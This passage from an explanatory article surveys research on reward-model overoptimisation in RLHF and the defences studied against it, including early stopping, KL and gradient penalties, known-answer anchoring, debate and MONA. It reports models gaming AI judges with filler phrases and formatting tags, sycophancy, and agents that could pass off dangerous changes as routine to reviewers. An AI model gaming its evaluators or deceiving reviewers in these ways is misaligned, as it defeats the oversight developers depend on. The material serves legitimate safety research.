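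*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested how to carry out each refresh in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter model replaced the human annotators. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest. The safest approach was to restart the language model from its original version every round. When the researchers continued from a model that had already overoptimized, it did not recover, even with a refreshed reward model. A late refresh is therefore worse than an early one, because the developer has to discard some of the training.

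The right interval between refreshes depends on the amount of search, and elapsed time is a poor measure of that. If a judge's scores stop tracking quality after a few hundred thousand outputs, a fast training run could need new judgements within a day, while a slow one could go months without them. More refreshes also bring diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues estimate that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of refreshes, so going from 10 to 100 adds no more than going from one to 10.

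### Stopping early and staying close to the start

Well-timed early stopping loses little of the possible gain. On Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for reinforcement learning, a run that stops at half the best number of steps still gets 85% of the possible gain.

Timing is the hard part, as Meta found with version 12 of its chatbot. On conversations with users, the reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test that followed, the share of people using the chatbot barely changed, and use per person fell by 2.9%. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The limit seems sensible, but it is based largely on one bad release.

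*EvalStop* (2026) compared several rules for deciding when to end a training run. Stopping at a fixed point ended 64.5% of the healthy runs. Waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the runs in which the model was exploiting its judge, and ended 24.7% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a separate evaluation of the model ended only 1.5% of the healthy runs. Early stopping therefore works best for a developer who already has a second, better measure of quality.

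A KL penalty limits the search more gradually than early stopping, but Gao and colleagues found that it had about the same effect. At a given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same however strong the penalty was. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the reward.

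Whether the penalty is worth using depends on the judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained two small models on grade-school maths, using either fixed rules or a small AI judge that could see the true answer. The table gives their accuracy on new problems.

| Judge | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
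|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points when reliable rules did the grading, but it prevented almost complete failure in the larger model when an AI judge did. The larger model's figures come from single runs. Without the penalty, the models learned to fool the AI judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. These results support some developers' recent decision to drop the KL penalty for tasks that rules can grade, but dropping it with an AI judge looks much riskier.

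The last column shows a different limit, also proposed by the same researchers, which penalizes large gradients. These tend to occur where a small change in the model makes a big difference to the reward. The idea is that sudden peaks in the reward are often mistakes by the judge, whereas real improvements tend to hold up under small changes. The penalty does not restrict how far the model can move from its starting point, and in one set of runs it added only about 1% to the time per step. But it does not protect against a mistake that covers a broad range of answers, such as a general preference for confident ones.

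### Questions with known answers

A few true answers can stabilize a judge that is otherwise easy to fool. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths without an answer key. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used its log probability of answering "Yes" as the reward.

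Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the answer key. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse.

They then showed the judge the true answers to some of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable with true answers to 10% of the questions and declined only slightly with 1%. Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers anchor the judge's idea of what is correct.

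The logarithm in the reward probably also slows the decline. Suppose persuasive filler raises the judge's probability of accepting a wrong answer from 90% to 99%, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. A judge that can see the true answer might give the same wrong answer a probability of 0.01%, which lowers the reward by about 9. If this happens on one question in 100, the average reduction is about 0.09, which almost cancels the gain from the filler.

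Using known answers for a small share of training questions takes little effort where those answers exist. DeepSeek-R1's preference training used at most about 12,800 questions, so 1–10% of them would have required 128 to 1,280 known answers. Nobody has shown that such small shares are enough for a larger model or a harder task.

The model in this experiment also couldn't tell which questions came with a true answer, because only the judge saw the answers. In practice, a model could learn to be accurate on maths problems, which have answer keys, and flattering on requests for personal advice, which don't, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot misbehaved only with the users who responded well to that behaviour. To give the judge reliable answers for advice too, a developer would probably have to pay experts to research some ordinary-looking requests.

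### Fixing one bias at a time

Developers who find that a judge favours long answers often subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else this changes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against an open reward model, with and without a length penalty, and repeated each run four times.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
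|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Model's stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues call this "bias substitution". Their explanation is that a model can save words by leaving out hedges, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. The shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning, which could explain some of the lost accuracy but not the added confidence.

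In earlier work on training directly from people's choices, Rafailov and colleagues also reported that correcting for length did not relieve overoptimization and might have made it worse.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of existing answers can reliably separate a successful correction of a judge's bias from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The harm appears only in the answers that a model produces when it optimizes against the corrected judge, and those depend on the model as well as the judge. The developer therefore has to run some optimization after each correction and check the new answers for other changes, such as in confidence or flattery. None of the 30 published works on correcting such biases that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence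 to show that the correction had worked, though some may have.

A developer who can fix only some of a judge's mistakes should usually start with the ones that recur across many questions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong.

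When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced the share of these answers to 2.5%. A wrong answer rewarded on one problem went unrewarded on the other 63, and the effect of that training partly carried over to the first. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, training on the other problems no longer discouraged it, and the share averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% between runs. Li and colleagues also found that corrections removing equal numbers of the checker's errors produced models whose accuracy differed by up to 38 points. By the same reasoning, a reward model's general tendency to reward flattery should matter more than an isolated factual mistake, though a multiplication experiment is only weak evidence about chatbots.

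### Better-equipped judges

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes for each judgement, but the passages take about 15 minutes to read. The simplest way to help them would be to allow the full 15 minutes, which at $30 an hour would raise the cost of each judgement from $1.50 to $7.50.

AI critiques can help reviewers find more flaws in the time they have. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) found that people noticed roughly 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) found that its critic model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, while catching about as many real bugs.

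In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges could read only the arguments and the quotations in them, not the passage the question was about. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

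Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested AI debaters on human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges who heard the debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the debate nor the passage it was about. Much of that difference comes simply from hearing about the passage. But judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, where nobody argued back, training the model for approval made judges less accurate.

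But debate doesn't always help. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found that people answered hard reading questions no better after a two-turn debate. The experiments in which debate helped also used questions that a debater could settle by quoting from a passage. For a forecast or strategic advice, there may be no such quotation, so the better speaker could win.

An assisted judge is still a fixed check if the assistant never changes. A model in training could learn which flaws the assistant misses, just as it learns the weaknesses of a reward model. The false acceptance rate would start lower than without the assistant, but search could still raise it.

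### Telling the model how reliable the judge is

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, kept the flawed judge and described its flaws to the model. Each training prompt included a label indicating how easily the judge could be misled. In testing, they described a judge who could not be misled at all, which the model had never seen in training.

The test used one-digit addition. The model was given a sum with a user's proposed answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the judge was. If those values were evenly spread, both responses earned the same on average, so training gave a model without labels for the judge's suggestibility little incentive to be honest. A model with labels could learn that honesty earns more when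 the judge is strict.

On average, the method cut the rate at which the model accepted wrong answers from 47.9% to 21.6%. Mismatched labels brought no such improvement, so the content of the labels mattered. But only six of the nine training runs learned to use the labels, and the other three stayed about as sycophantic as before. A developer could test several runs and keep a good one if some questions have known answers.

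In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, though it refused more often. The labels therefore prevented only about half of the drop caused by training on slanted articles.

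The method can only correct flaws that somebody has noticed and can describe. For example, a developer who doesn't know that annotators trust invented statistics can't describe that flaw in a label.

### Approving each step in advance

An AI agent can also get a high score with a series of actions whose purpose the reviewer doesn't understand. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to remove the reward for such plans.

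In ordinary reinforcement learning, a good final result makes all the steps that led to it more likely. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and it earns a reward if the program passes. Easy tests make the reward easier to get, so training encourages the agent to write them. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends only on whether a reviewer thinks they are good. The reviewer may look as far ahead as they like, but the program's later success doesn't add to that reward.

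Marklund and colleagues imagine a power-grid agent that could loosen safety limits. MONA would likewise reward the agent for doing so only if a reviewer had judged in advance that this was a good idea.

Under MONA, an agent no longer learns from good results that its reviewers failed to predict. An unusual strategy that would have worked gets no credit if it looks pointless beforehand. The loss in performance should therefore be smallest in work that reviewers understand well, and largest where developers hope that AI will outperform the reviewers.

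Under MONA, the agent can still search for ways past the reviewer within a single step. Training favours whatever wins approval, so the agent could learn to present a dangerous change as routine maintenance or support it with false evidence. Looking further ahead won't help a reviewer who believes the false evidence. MONA also relies on reviewers to reject dangerous actions, but the testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands that nobody had tried to disguise.
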